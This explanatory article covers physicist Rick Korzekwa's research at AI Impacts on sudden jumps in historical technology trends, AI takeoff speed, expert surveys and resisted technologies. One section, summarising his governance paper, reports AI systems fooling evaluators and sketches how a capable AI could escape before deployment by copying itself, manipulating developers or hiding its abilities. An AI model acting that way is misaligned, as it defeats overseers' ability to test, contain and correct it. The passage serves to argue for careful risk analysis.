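# Rick Korzekwa on sudden technological progress and AI forecasting

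## Korzekwa's career and his work at AI Impacts

Rick (Richard) Korzekwa is a physicist who has studied how technologies advance and what their history implies for artificial intelligence. By early 2019 he had joined AI Impacts, a small research group on the future of AI, and he later became its director. There he was one of four primary authors on a study of sudden jumps in 38 historical technology trends. He also wrote about how major inventions arrive and how long AI takes to get from beginner to expert human performance. This work bears on a dispute over whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly once it reaches roughly human ability. Korzekwa is now a project manager at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

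According to his FAR.AI staff profile, *Rick Korzekwa*, Korzekwa earned his PhD at the University of Texas at Austin, where he focused on experimental plasma physics (the study of electrically charged gases) and nonlinear optics (the study of how intense light interacts with matter). His Foresight Institute profile, also titled *Rick Korzekwa*, lists contributions to published work in pharmacology, materials science and nuclear physics. That range suited AI Impacts, where a researcher might need to learn a new field to answer a single question. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, Korzekwa recalled writing to a specialist in bird aerodynamics and mentioning his physics degree. The specialist replied with a very short answer that was useful only because it could rely on physics jargon. At FAR.AI, Korzekwa supports a research team on deception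 and helps with recruiting and grantmaking.

### AI Impacts and the turn to history

Katja Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, co-founded AI Impacts and is still its lead researcher. AI Impacts aims to improve understanding of the likely effects of human-level AI. It writes for researchers, philanthropists and policymakers whose decisions depend on what they expect from the technology.

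AI Impacts breaks large questions into smaller ones. *Why work at AI Impacts?* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of how likely a sudden jump in AI progress is at around human-level performance. The answer depends partly on whether such jumps are common in technology generally, which in turn depends partly on cases such as whether penicillin caused an abrupt change in syphilis trends. The group turned to history because researchers can settle the penicillin question with old medical statistics but can't settle the question about AI that way.

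Another reason for Grace was that she distrusts very abstract reasoning about complicated situations, and thought that people in the AI risk debate often relied on empirical claims that fail when someone checks them. She estimated that ten to a hundred times as much labour went into trying to change the course of AI as into understanding the situation. She compared the field unfavourably with climate science, where many researchers have worked for decades.

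The method is weakest when it uses answers to small questions to answer larger ones. Grace herself describes the small questions as harder to use on their own. A finding about penicillin informs a forecast about AI only if the two belong to the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. A commenter on LessWrong put this objection to Korzekwa bluntly, arguing that the only lesson of history is to learn no lessons from it, especially about AI. Korzekwa called that "a pretty wild claim", but agreed that human-level AI is unprecedented and might depart drastically from past experience. He said he was not claiming any "laws or hard rules" of technology, only that some things usually happen and that the exceptions often have identifiable causes. This modest position leaves open how much weight the usual pattern deserves in a case as unusual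 as human-level AI.

### What "takeoff" means

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that is far more capable or transforms the world. It is called fast if the transition is abrupt and slow if it is gradual. People often confuse the speed of takeoff with the date it begins. If one forecaster expects takeoff to start in 2035 and another expects it to start in 2045, but both expect it to last six months, they disagree about the date and not the speed. A third forecaster who expects takeoff to start in 2035 and last fifteen years agrees with the first about the date but expects a slow takeoff.

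In LessWrong comments from October 2024 on the term "slow takeoff", Korzekwa insisted that a later curve is not a slower one. He granted that the wording confuses people.

Progress can be fast and still be continuous, meaning that it follows its earlier trend. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, yet each year's value is predictable from the last. AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" for abrupt progress well ahead of the earlier trend, and measures it in years of progress at the past rate. If a metric (the quantity tracked over time, such as the span of the longest bridge) has risen by 2 units a year and then suddenly gains 60, the jump is worth 60 ÷ 2 = 30 years. If the past trend is exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead. When a metric that used to double every five years suddenly improves eightfold, it has doubled three times, which is worth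 15 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the size of the improvement, so a technology that was already improving quickly can advance enormously without producing one.

Grace explained in 2022 that these distinctions matter because they call for different preparations. If the relevant AI is five years away, she would plan for specific actors in a situation much like the present one and try to align systems much like current ones. With twenty years, there is time for slower basic research and for building relationships with institutions. With a hundred, she would work on society's general capacity to respond to technological risk. Preparations also depend on how fast the transition happens. If superhuman AI arrives before anyone notices it coming,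 safety depends on a technical solution that someone has proved complete in advance, or on coordination to avoid triggering the event. If the transition takes weeks, people need contingency plans they can carry out immediately. If it takes years, there is some scope for trial and correction. If it takes decades, engineers could make AI safer the way they make most things safer, by building systems, watching them and fixing what goes wrong, with help from regulation and cooperation.

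### Surveys of AI researchers

Historical trends and the judgement of the people who build AI are both evidence about these questions. At AI Impacts, Korzekwa investigated surveys of experts, among other subjects. Grace led the group's Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the team wrote individually to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, obscured the topic in the invitation and paid people to take part. Fifteen percent of those invited took part. To fit in more questions, the team randomly assigned questions to each respondent, so most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of the sample. It also asked the same question in several forms. For example,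 half the respondents might estimate the probability that an event happens by a given year, while the other half estimate the year by which that probability reaches a given level.

The result on extinction attracted the most attention. Every respondent who finished the survey considered such outcomes in two ways, and across the wordings the median answer was a 5 or 10 percent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similar. Critics suspected that unworried researchers had given up partway through. Grace replied with a worst-case calculation, which assumes that the 5 percent who dropped out were the least concerned, and that the least concerned 5 percent of those remaining skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5 percent.

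That settles the worry about dropouts but does less to address the 85 percent who never started. Grace thinks it unlikely that concerned researchers inflated the figures much by being more likely to take the survey, and the team compared the demographics of respondents with those of a large number of non-respondents. But demographics don't show how worried a person is about AI, so the disguised invitation is probably the better safeguard. The team also found in its early rounds, and has reported since, that answers change with how a question is framed. The survey is good evidence that serious concern is common in the field, but weaker evidence for any exact probability. It is even less direct evidence about takeoff, because a researcher could put 5 percent on catastrophe while expecting either a rapid or a gradual takeoff.

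### Technologies that people chose not to build

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but declined to pursue it because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Work based on trends and surveys, by contrast, tends to assume that people will pursue a valuable technology once they can. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, completed three case studies, and Korzekwa drew provisional lessons from them in April 2023 in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Korzekwa warned that he sounded somewhat more confident in the piece than he was, and that Heninger might not agree with all of it.

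Geoengineering involves the largest sums. Cooling the planet, for instance by dispersing aerosols in the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research into whether it is feasible and safe. Many countries also blocked or slowed the construction of nuclear power plants, which in some cases caused thousands of deaths and tens of billions of dollars in costs a year. Italy banned nuclear power outright, while safety oversight in the United States made plants ten times as expensive to build. The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had been approved through ordinary testing.

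Korzekwa's main lesson is that social norms can restrain a technology, especially when enforceable rules back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Scientists have unusual influence early on, because their communities are small and a few prestigious members can sway them. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators also have an incentive to restrain technology, because they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

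A second lesson is that a technology's trend depends partly on how much of it people are willing to build. The cost of a technology usually falls as a power of the total amount produced, C = C₁ × N^(−b), where C₁ is the cost of the first unit, N the number made so far and b a constant. Every doubling of N therefore cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20 percent, three doublings bring the cost down to about half. Nuclear power seems to have followed such a curve until around 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with design, which slowed the learning that would have made plants cheaper and safer. The problem is more circular for geoengineering, because opponents of experiments cite a lack of safety evidence that their opposition helps to maintain.

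Korzekwa's largest doubt about these cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna could have captured that gain, because demand was not changing that quickly. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been to public health, spread over millions of people. He could not say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. This is a serious gap, because the project's own definition requires an actor who could expect to profit. The profit is easier to see with AI, and he pointed to Microsoft's then-recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

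He expected norms to be powerful in AI too, though with reservations. The taboo on geoengineering took hold when the field was young, whereas AI already had a large body of research and many people had built careers in it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. A rule that stops most nuclear plants also prevents most of the waste, since waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the world, a rule that stopped most such systems would be inadequate.

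### Product safety and the moment of danger

Limits on deployment slowed the development of nuclear power. Korzekwa was very uncertain whether they would also slow the development of dangerous AI, which developers might be able to advance with little deployment. He had given one reason why this matters two months earlier, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023). The paper criticises a common type of policy proposal, in which a developer builds a system, someone evaluates it, and the developer then either releases it or works on it further. Cars and social media feeds fit this model. A faulty brake line, for example, is of little concern to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa thought the model failed for advanced AI in two ways.

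The first is that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a finished system is safe by examining or testing it. A system may learn something that works in training but fails later, or find a solution that its evaluators cannot judge. OpenAI once used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp an object, and the robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another experiment, a researcher studying simulated evolution tested each mutant in a separate environment to eliminate those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it.

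He also argues that an AI can do harm before anyone deploys it. A capable system may seek influence outside its test environment, and those in charge may struggle to contain it. It could copy itself over the internet, manipulate its developers or exploit weaknesses in hardware. Escape might not require great ability. Phishing messages fool people every day, and in 1988 the Morris worm, which could not make high-level decisions, spread within 24 hours to an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet.

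When Korzekwa wrote, he had stronger evidence that testing was unreliable than that AI could cause harm before deployment. Some small AI systems had already fooled their evaluators, but his case for harm before deployment relied on general reasoning about why capable systems would seek power and on analogies to malware and fraud. He thought product-safety rules might still form part of a good policy, especially early on. He did not offer a complete alternative, but he proposed some principles, including that public risk from AI begins during development.

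Korzekwa ended by warning against waiting for signs of danger before acting, because AI might acquire the ability to seek power and conceal its actions "with relatively little warning". This is compatible with his group's finding that large jumps were uncommon in the history of technology. Capability can rise smoothly and still cross a dangerous threshold before institutions notice, particularly if the system has reason to hide what it can do.

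### Did ChatGPT break a record?

The following month Korzekwa examined news reports that ChatGPT had broken records by reaching 1 million users in less than a week and 100 million in less than two months. In *How popular is ChatGPT?* he traced the first figure to a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the second to the web analytics firm Similarweb. The claim of a record seemed to originate with an analyst at the bank UBS, who had said only, "We cannot remember an app scaling at this pace".

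He then collected figures for other services. Instagram took 854 days to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took 61, but the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016. Adjusting for growth in the number of internet users would not restore ChatGPT's record, since any growth after 2016 would have made it easier for ChatGPT to gain users. Korzekwa concluded that ChatGPT was an outlier but that the claim of an outright record was false.

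The best objection came from a commenter who said that Pokémon is "insanely popular", so falling short of a Pokémon game need not mean anything. Korzekwa replied that beating something that popular would have been notable, and that ChatGPT had not done it. This reply is enough to defend his conclusion, because the claim he was testing was about a record. The objection is stronger against anyone who would take the result as a sign that ChatGPT mattered less than people thought, but Korzekwa did not take it that way. He found months of publicity before Pokémon GO's release and no news articles about ChatGPT before its launch, and he thought it "a big deal" that ChatGPT had outgrown most other services without marketing.

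The Pokémon GO figure also counts downloads, while the ChatGPT figure counts users. Korzekwa expects downloads to run higher, so the true gap may be smaller than the one between 27 and 61 days. He spent one or two researcher-days on the work and said he had probably made some mistakes. The project was close to what Grace wanted from the group, which was to find questions that a day and a rough calculation could substantially clarify, though she admitted that its investigations usually grew much larger.

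### AI Impacts after Korzekwa

AI Impacts was always small. In March 2022 it had two full-time people, down from as many as seven in one earlier summer, and Grace hoped to get back to at least four. It now lists Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles, and names Korzekwa and Heninger among its past contributors. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The surveys have continued. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon, and her post was still the newest on the group's blog in mid-April 2026.

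## Measuring sudden jumps in historical technology trends

AI Impacts began collecting cases of sudden technological progress in 2015 and last made substantial changes to the collection in April 2020. The team wanted a baseline for judging how likely a large jump is in AI. The rarer such jumps are across technologies, the more someone who expects one in AI needs a specific reason to think AI is different.

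Korzekwa was a primary author of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), along with Grace, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. He also drew the diagram showing how the team measures a jump, and carried out at least three of the 21 case studies, all three in physics. Of these, he was the primary author of *Historic trends in slow light technology* (2020) and *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019), and the primary researcher for *Historic trends in light intensity*.

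### How the team measured a jump

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. The suggestions came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on the group's website, and image searches for graphs with sudden bends. About fifty were still unexamined or unfinished when the group wrote up its procedure in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

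For each suggestion it took up, the team looked for a metric with usable historical data. A new cotton gin, for example, might change the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries, and the team often chose among such metrics based on which data had survived. It avoided metrics that someone could contrive to show a jump, giving the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest grocer for it.

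For each data point, the researchers then decided what the previous trend had been. They usually treated it as linear or exponential, favoring exponential in unclear cases, and calculated the average rate between the first and last points of the part they thought relevant. They assumed a faster trend had begun after two surprising points in a row, but not after just one.

For a linear trend, the size of the jump in years is then

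(new value − old value) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed.

In the project's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a metric that stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once shows no discontinuity.

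For an exponential trend it is

log₂(new value ÷ old value) × past doubling time − years elapsed.

The choice between the two formulas can greatly change the measured size of a jump. In an invented example, a metric goes from 50 to 100 in ten years and then reaches 800 in the next five. On a linear trend, the past rate is 5 units a year, so the gain of 700 units would have taken 140 years. Subtracting the five years it actually took leaves a jump of 135 years, which is a large discontinuity. On an exponential trend, the metric had been doubling every ten years, so the three doublings from 100 to 800 would have taken 30 years. The jump is then 25 years, which is a moderate discontinuity.

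Finally, Grace judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. A new record far from a line drawn through four scattered points is not very surprising, since nobody should have had much confidence in the line. The list of robust jumps therefore depends on one person's judgement. Grace expected further work to change a few details, but said she would be surprised if the list of large robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

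### What the team found

Across 38 trends, the team found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, because one event can move several trends at once, as the Eiffel Tower did for different definitions of the tallest structure. After considering the quality of the earlier trends, Grace found that ten events produced large robust discontinuities and five produced moderate robust ones. The other 48 departed from trends too short, sparse or noisy for the departure to mean much.

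The ten large robust events were:

| Event | Year | Metric | Approximate jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
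| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 for payloads |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 500 |
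| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. These jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of a trend's history, but they were large enough to account for about 14 percent of total progress in an average trend, and 38 percent in the trends that had at least one.

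Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had earlier thought that few existed because good examples were hard to find. Better suggestions then arrived, and the team kept finding jumps where it had not been looking. She also attributed the higher count, less excitingly, to systematic calculation, which turns up many non-robust jumps that nobody would notice on a graph. She was unsure how important those were.

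Four of the ten events involve speed across the Atlantic, and the 1919 flight suggests why that metric is prone to jumps. An aeroplane's speed didn't count towards the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time planes had the range, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all of that improvement entered the record at once. Grace thought that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way, because a ballistic missile can't travel that far without going very fast. Steady progress in one metric can therefore produce a discontinuity in another, and people who track the first may be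 able to predict it.

### Nuclear weapons, the telegraph and penicillin

The largest robust jump the team measured was in explosives. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress on an exponential trend, and at more than 3,000 years if the trend is linear or leaves out early gunpowder.

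Yet the team could not show that the first nuclear weapons were any cheaper for the energy they released. It estimated that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough and probably understates the cost of a TNT weapon, since the lower figure covers only the explosive. The result matters because some theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in energy per weight.

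The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a large jump in speed only for short messages. Before it, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives the cable a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, a length the team chose somewhat arbitrarily. But the cable took about 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. At that pace, anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped working after a few weeks.

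Penicillin, by contrast, was a famous breakthrough, but the team found no discontinuity. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, but the largest departure from the trend was only five years of progress and came in about 1940, before doctors had penicillin. Reported cases never departed from their trend by more than four years of progress, although the team had only three years of earlier data for comparison.

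*Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (AI Impacts, 2020) tentatively concludes that syphilis treatment was already improving too fast for penicillin to stand out, partly because the older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90 percent of patients who finished it. That treatment took a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin cut the treatment to about eight days, an enormous improvement for patients, but the arsenic drugs had themselves replaced mercury, which was often deadly, only about three decades earlier. The team looked only briefly at the costs of treatment, so a jump there remains possible.

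### Jumps and changes in the growth rate

A discontinuity often marks the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the highest temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, someone who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow.

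Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it. The method alone also gives some reason to expect the pattern. When growth suddenly speeds up, the next record is ahead of the old trend, and the team kept using the old trend until two records in a row had beaten it. Faster growth can therefore be counted as a discontinuity even when no single advance was exceptional.

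Korzekwa's study of light intensity shows how the baseline affects the measured size of a jump. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 424 BC and 1943. In 1943, scientists on the Manhattan Project were using argon flashes, which are made by sending a shock wave from a high explosive through argon gas. The flashes were a jump equal to about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Lasers arrived in 1960 and eventually produced light some 16 orders of magnitude more intense than an argon flash, but they caused no discontinuity of even ten years because AI Impacts measured them against a much faster trend. The argon jump is not on the list of ten because Grace did not consider it robust. No second researcher checked the intensity estimates, which depended heavily on Korzekwa's knowledge of the subject.

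Land speed records similarly began rising faster after the first jet-propelled car, going from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Measured against a single linear trend, they had no discontinuities of more than ten years of progress, because the new records came so close together. Such an acceleration could matter as much as a jump to someone worried about a fast AI takeoff.

### How much depends on the choice of trend

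The team picked its trends because someone thought they had jumped, so the 32 percent figure is a loose upper bound on how often technology trends in general contain a large robust jump. The bound is loose because the team covered only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps outside that period. The figure is not an estimate of the chance that a given measure of AI will jump. A random sample of trends would be more useful for estimating that chance, and Grace listed it among the open questions.

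The choice of curve is a separate problem, and the *Great Eastern* is the clearest example. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's passenger ship was about six times as large by volume as any other ship when it launched in 1858. The team lacked a long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which had recently been about the same size as the largest civilian vessels. On an exponential trend, the ship was 416 years early by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years early by weight.

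But warship tonnage fits another curve better, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) explains:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3),

where c and d are constants. This is a type of hyperbola. As the year approaches 1869, the denominator falls to zero and the predicted ship becomes infinitely large. Measured against this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early in tonnage, or 13 by weight. It could hardly have been earlier, since the curve allows for a ship of any size about 11 years after the launch. The warships' own discontinuities, eleven in tonnage and six in weight, disappear as well.

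The hyperbola describes the years before 1858 well but was useless as a forecast of the years after 1869. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, avoided choosing a curve by finding when another ship first exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length. That happened in 1899, which makes the *Great Eastern* 41 years early. This calculation needs hindsight, and it measures how long other builders took to catch up, which isn't quite the same as distance from a past trend. The ship was clearly exceptional for its time, but estimates of how far ahead it was range from about a decade to four centuries.

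The team did not treat all such cases alike. Optical fibre looks like a 27-year jump in telecommunications if earlier progress was exponential, but it produces no jump above ten years if progress was double exponential, meaning that the logarithm of the metric grew exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses the double exponential curve, which fits better, and reports no discontinuity. The *Great Eastern*, however, stayed on the list of ten based on an exponential curve, so a stricter rule about curves might have shortened the list. According to a January 2023 note, the telecommunications study contains uncorrected errors, though they probably don't affect its conclusion.

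Sempere took up the question from AI Impacts' published list of research projects, but collected separate data and also studied how long it took to travel round the world. Sempere found four jumps in travel time, and their sizes again depended on the model. The switch from ships to aircraft in 1931, where Sempere had the best data, was a jump of 11 years if progress is measured by time saved, and about 40 years if it is measured by halvings of the time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was a jump of 1 year by the first measure and 27.5 years by the second. Sempere also warned that the *Great Eastern* is poor evidence of how common such jumps are, because it had come up because it was surprising.

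The number of discontinuities also varied with the kind of metric. The team classed 16 of its metrics as product features, meaning desirable qualities other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. Six metrics came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, and averaged only 0.3 each. Three came close to measuring overall value, including cost, and had none, though good data on value is so scarce that the team could easily have missed some.

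One possible explanation is that sustained effort makes progress smoother. People who care about a metric adopt small improvements as they become available, while a neglected metric can jump when someone finally has a reason to improve it. The Paris Gun may be an example, because it sacrificed accuracy and payload for enough range to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Korzekwa's case studies weakly support this idea. Researchers had shown little interest in peak light intensity before the argon flash, and slowing light was not a major goal before the mid-1990s, when one measure of it jumped by 22 years of progress and then by 37. However, AI Impacts points out that the slow-light trends were so short that a change of pace was never very surprising. Particle accelerators had no discontinuity above ten years on any of the three measures Korzekwa checked.

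This is probably the most useful result for thinking about AI, where developers put great effort into general performance. It suggests that jumps should be more common in narrow or neglected abilities than in AI systems' overall usefulness.

### Trends in AI

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither has a discontinuity of more than ten years. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling images, with an error rate of 16.4 percent. No team had got below 25 percent in the two previous years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the result 3 years ahead of the trend when measured by the raw error rate, 4 years by its logarithm and 6 years by its reciprocal.

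This was a weak test because there were only two years of earlier results. AlexNet's drop of about nine percentage points in the error rate counted as four years of progress in one. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead on the raw measure, so AlexNet could hardly have produced a discontinuity on that measure, however important it was.

The chess record is much better evidence because it runs from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the Elo rating, a score based on game results, of the best program a Swedish association tested each year. The largest departure from the trend was equal to four years of progress. It came in 2008, when faster computers and a strong new program entered the association's tests at about the same time. Progress was otherwise so regular that even this stood out. But chess is one game,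 and Grace acknowledged that two AI trends weren't very many.

Later work has tried to measure AI more broadly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) combined results from many tests on a single scale, so researchers can look for accelerations even after models have mastered the individual tests. They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers needed roughly a sixth as much computation to reach the same capability. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden efficiency gain of about 6¹⁰, or 60 million times. A far smaller gain could still change what AI can do within months, and a forecaster who watched only for discontinuities would probably miss it.

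## How major inventions arrive, and what that suggests about AI takeoff

The size of a discontinuity shows how far a metric jumped, but not how useful the invention behind it was at first or how quickly people improved it. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns that Korzekwa noticed in how major inventions arrive while working on the case studies. First versions nearly always have little practical use, and improvement then speeds up. Lesser-known advances usually come before the invention, and experts disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it.

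Korzekwa wrote about technologies, such as flight, the laser and the transistor, that gave people important new abilities. He left out record-breaking ships and buildings, which he thought mostly showed that someone wanted to build something big and had the means to do it.

Korzekwa offered the patterns as impressions. Most of his examples were originally candidates for discontinuities, and the team had favoured candidates with clear metrics, so the sample was biased. He looked for counterexamples but did not run a statistical test. He put the chance that at least one pattern was mostly wrong at roughly 50 percent. If the four patterns were equally likely to fail, independently of one another, he would be about 84 percent confident in each (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). He also guessed that new evidence would lead him to apply the patterns to a narrower class of technologies. Narrowing the class is reasonable,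 but it makes the patterns harder to refute, and AI could fall outside it.

### First versions are usually poor

Theodore Maiman's first laser, in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. His competitors were working on designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right, which seems to be part of why he succeeded first. Korzekwa's explanation is that each change to a design improves a few qualities, often at the expense of others, so the easiest way to reach a milestone is to neglect whatever it doesn't require. Engineers preparing a First World War bomber to cross the Atlantic needed range and could give up its ability to carry bombs. The first such flight took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. By building crude versions, engineers also learn things they need to know to make practical ones.

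A poor first version can still produce a large discontinuity. The 1919 flight and the 1858 telegraph cable are both on Grace's list of ten large robust jumps, because each was far ahead on one measure but nearly useless on others. A crude new system therefore doesn't show that progress has been smooth.

The pattern also depends on what counts as the first version. A critic on LessWrong asked whether the first steam engine was Thomas Newcomen's or an ancient steam-powered device, which would be millennia older. Another commenter thought steam was the best example Korzekwa could have used. Denis Papin and Thomas Savery had built nearly useless steam devices before Newcomen, whose own engine was practical only for pumping water out of coal mines. Steam does fit the pattern, but almost any technology will if one can keep looking for a cruder ancestor.

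### Improvement then speeds up

Between 1800 and 1945, the highest intensity available from artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. At that rate, intensity increases roughly a billionfold in fifteen years, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. Doctors successfully used a laser in eye surgery within 18 months of its invention. Nuclear weapons also improved quickly, and by 1960 some released about 1,000 times as much energy for their weight as the first one.

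Korzekwa suggested that the first version of an invention leaves many easy improvements for others to find, and that people learn faster once they can build and use it. He was less sure that these reasons explained accelerations lasting decades. The speed of crossing the Atlantic took roughly 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam. Growing use of steamships might have driven that improvement, or steam power might have sped up technological progress in general.

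Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in computer chips, is an awkward counterexample, given that AI depends on computers. Computer hardware improved remarkably smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology. The laser example is also less clean than the two doubling times suggest. Light intensity improved slowly until the 1930s and then quickly, so the ten-year average combines a long period of slow progress with a late burst, and part of the acceleration came before the laser.

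In a February 2023 comment, Korzekwa reported that unpublished data showed no sign that a large advance slows later progress, as it might if it used up improvements that would otherwise have come afterwards. This fits the team's finding that changes in growth rate often coincide with discontinuities, but other researchers can't check the unpublished data. In a December 2023 comment, he argued that S-curves, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, come mainly from changes in design rather than investment. If so, a plateau may mean that a design is near its limits, and a new design could start another rapid climb.

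### Earlier advances and divided experts

Korzekwa was often surprised to find that progress before a famous invention had been fast enough to shrink or eliminate its discontinuity. Penicillin, for instance, arrived during major improvements in public health and in treatments for bacterial infection. Electrical discharge lamps and then the argon flash preceded the laser.

One explanation is that the same pressures produce both the famous advance and the lesser ones. War increases interest in explosives of every kind, and conventional explosives saw at least one notable advance a few years before the first nuclear weapon. Another is that researchers explore more widely once an old method stops improving. Nobody would have needed the argon flash if researchers could have made arc lamps bright enough. But Korzekwa admitted that there may be nothing special to explain. Technology in general was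 accelerating for most of the period from 1700 to 2000, so almost anything invented then followed unusually fast progress. He also had no clear rule for how impressive an earlier advance must be to count, and found this pattern less striking than the acceleration afterwards.

Penicillin is also his best example of expert disagreement. Its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain pursued it as an injection. Korzekwa largely blames scepticism and misunderstanding about its properties for a ten-year delay in its development. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph disagreed about how signals travel along very long cables, which eventually led to the cable's failure. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected their bomb not to work at all.

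Some disagreement is to be expected, because it often takes a successful demonstration to settle the question. Korzekwa found it more notable that researchers disagreed about such basic facts, though he thought they "mostly knew what they didn't know". For example, they argued about penicillin's stability and solubility, but not about whether the mould produced an antibacterial substance.

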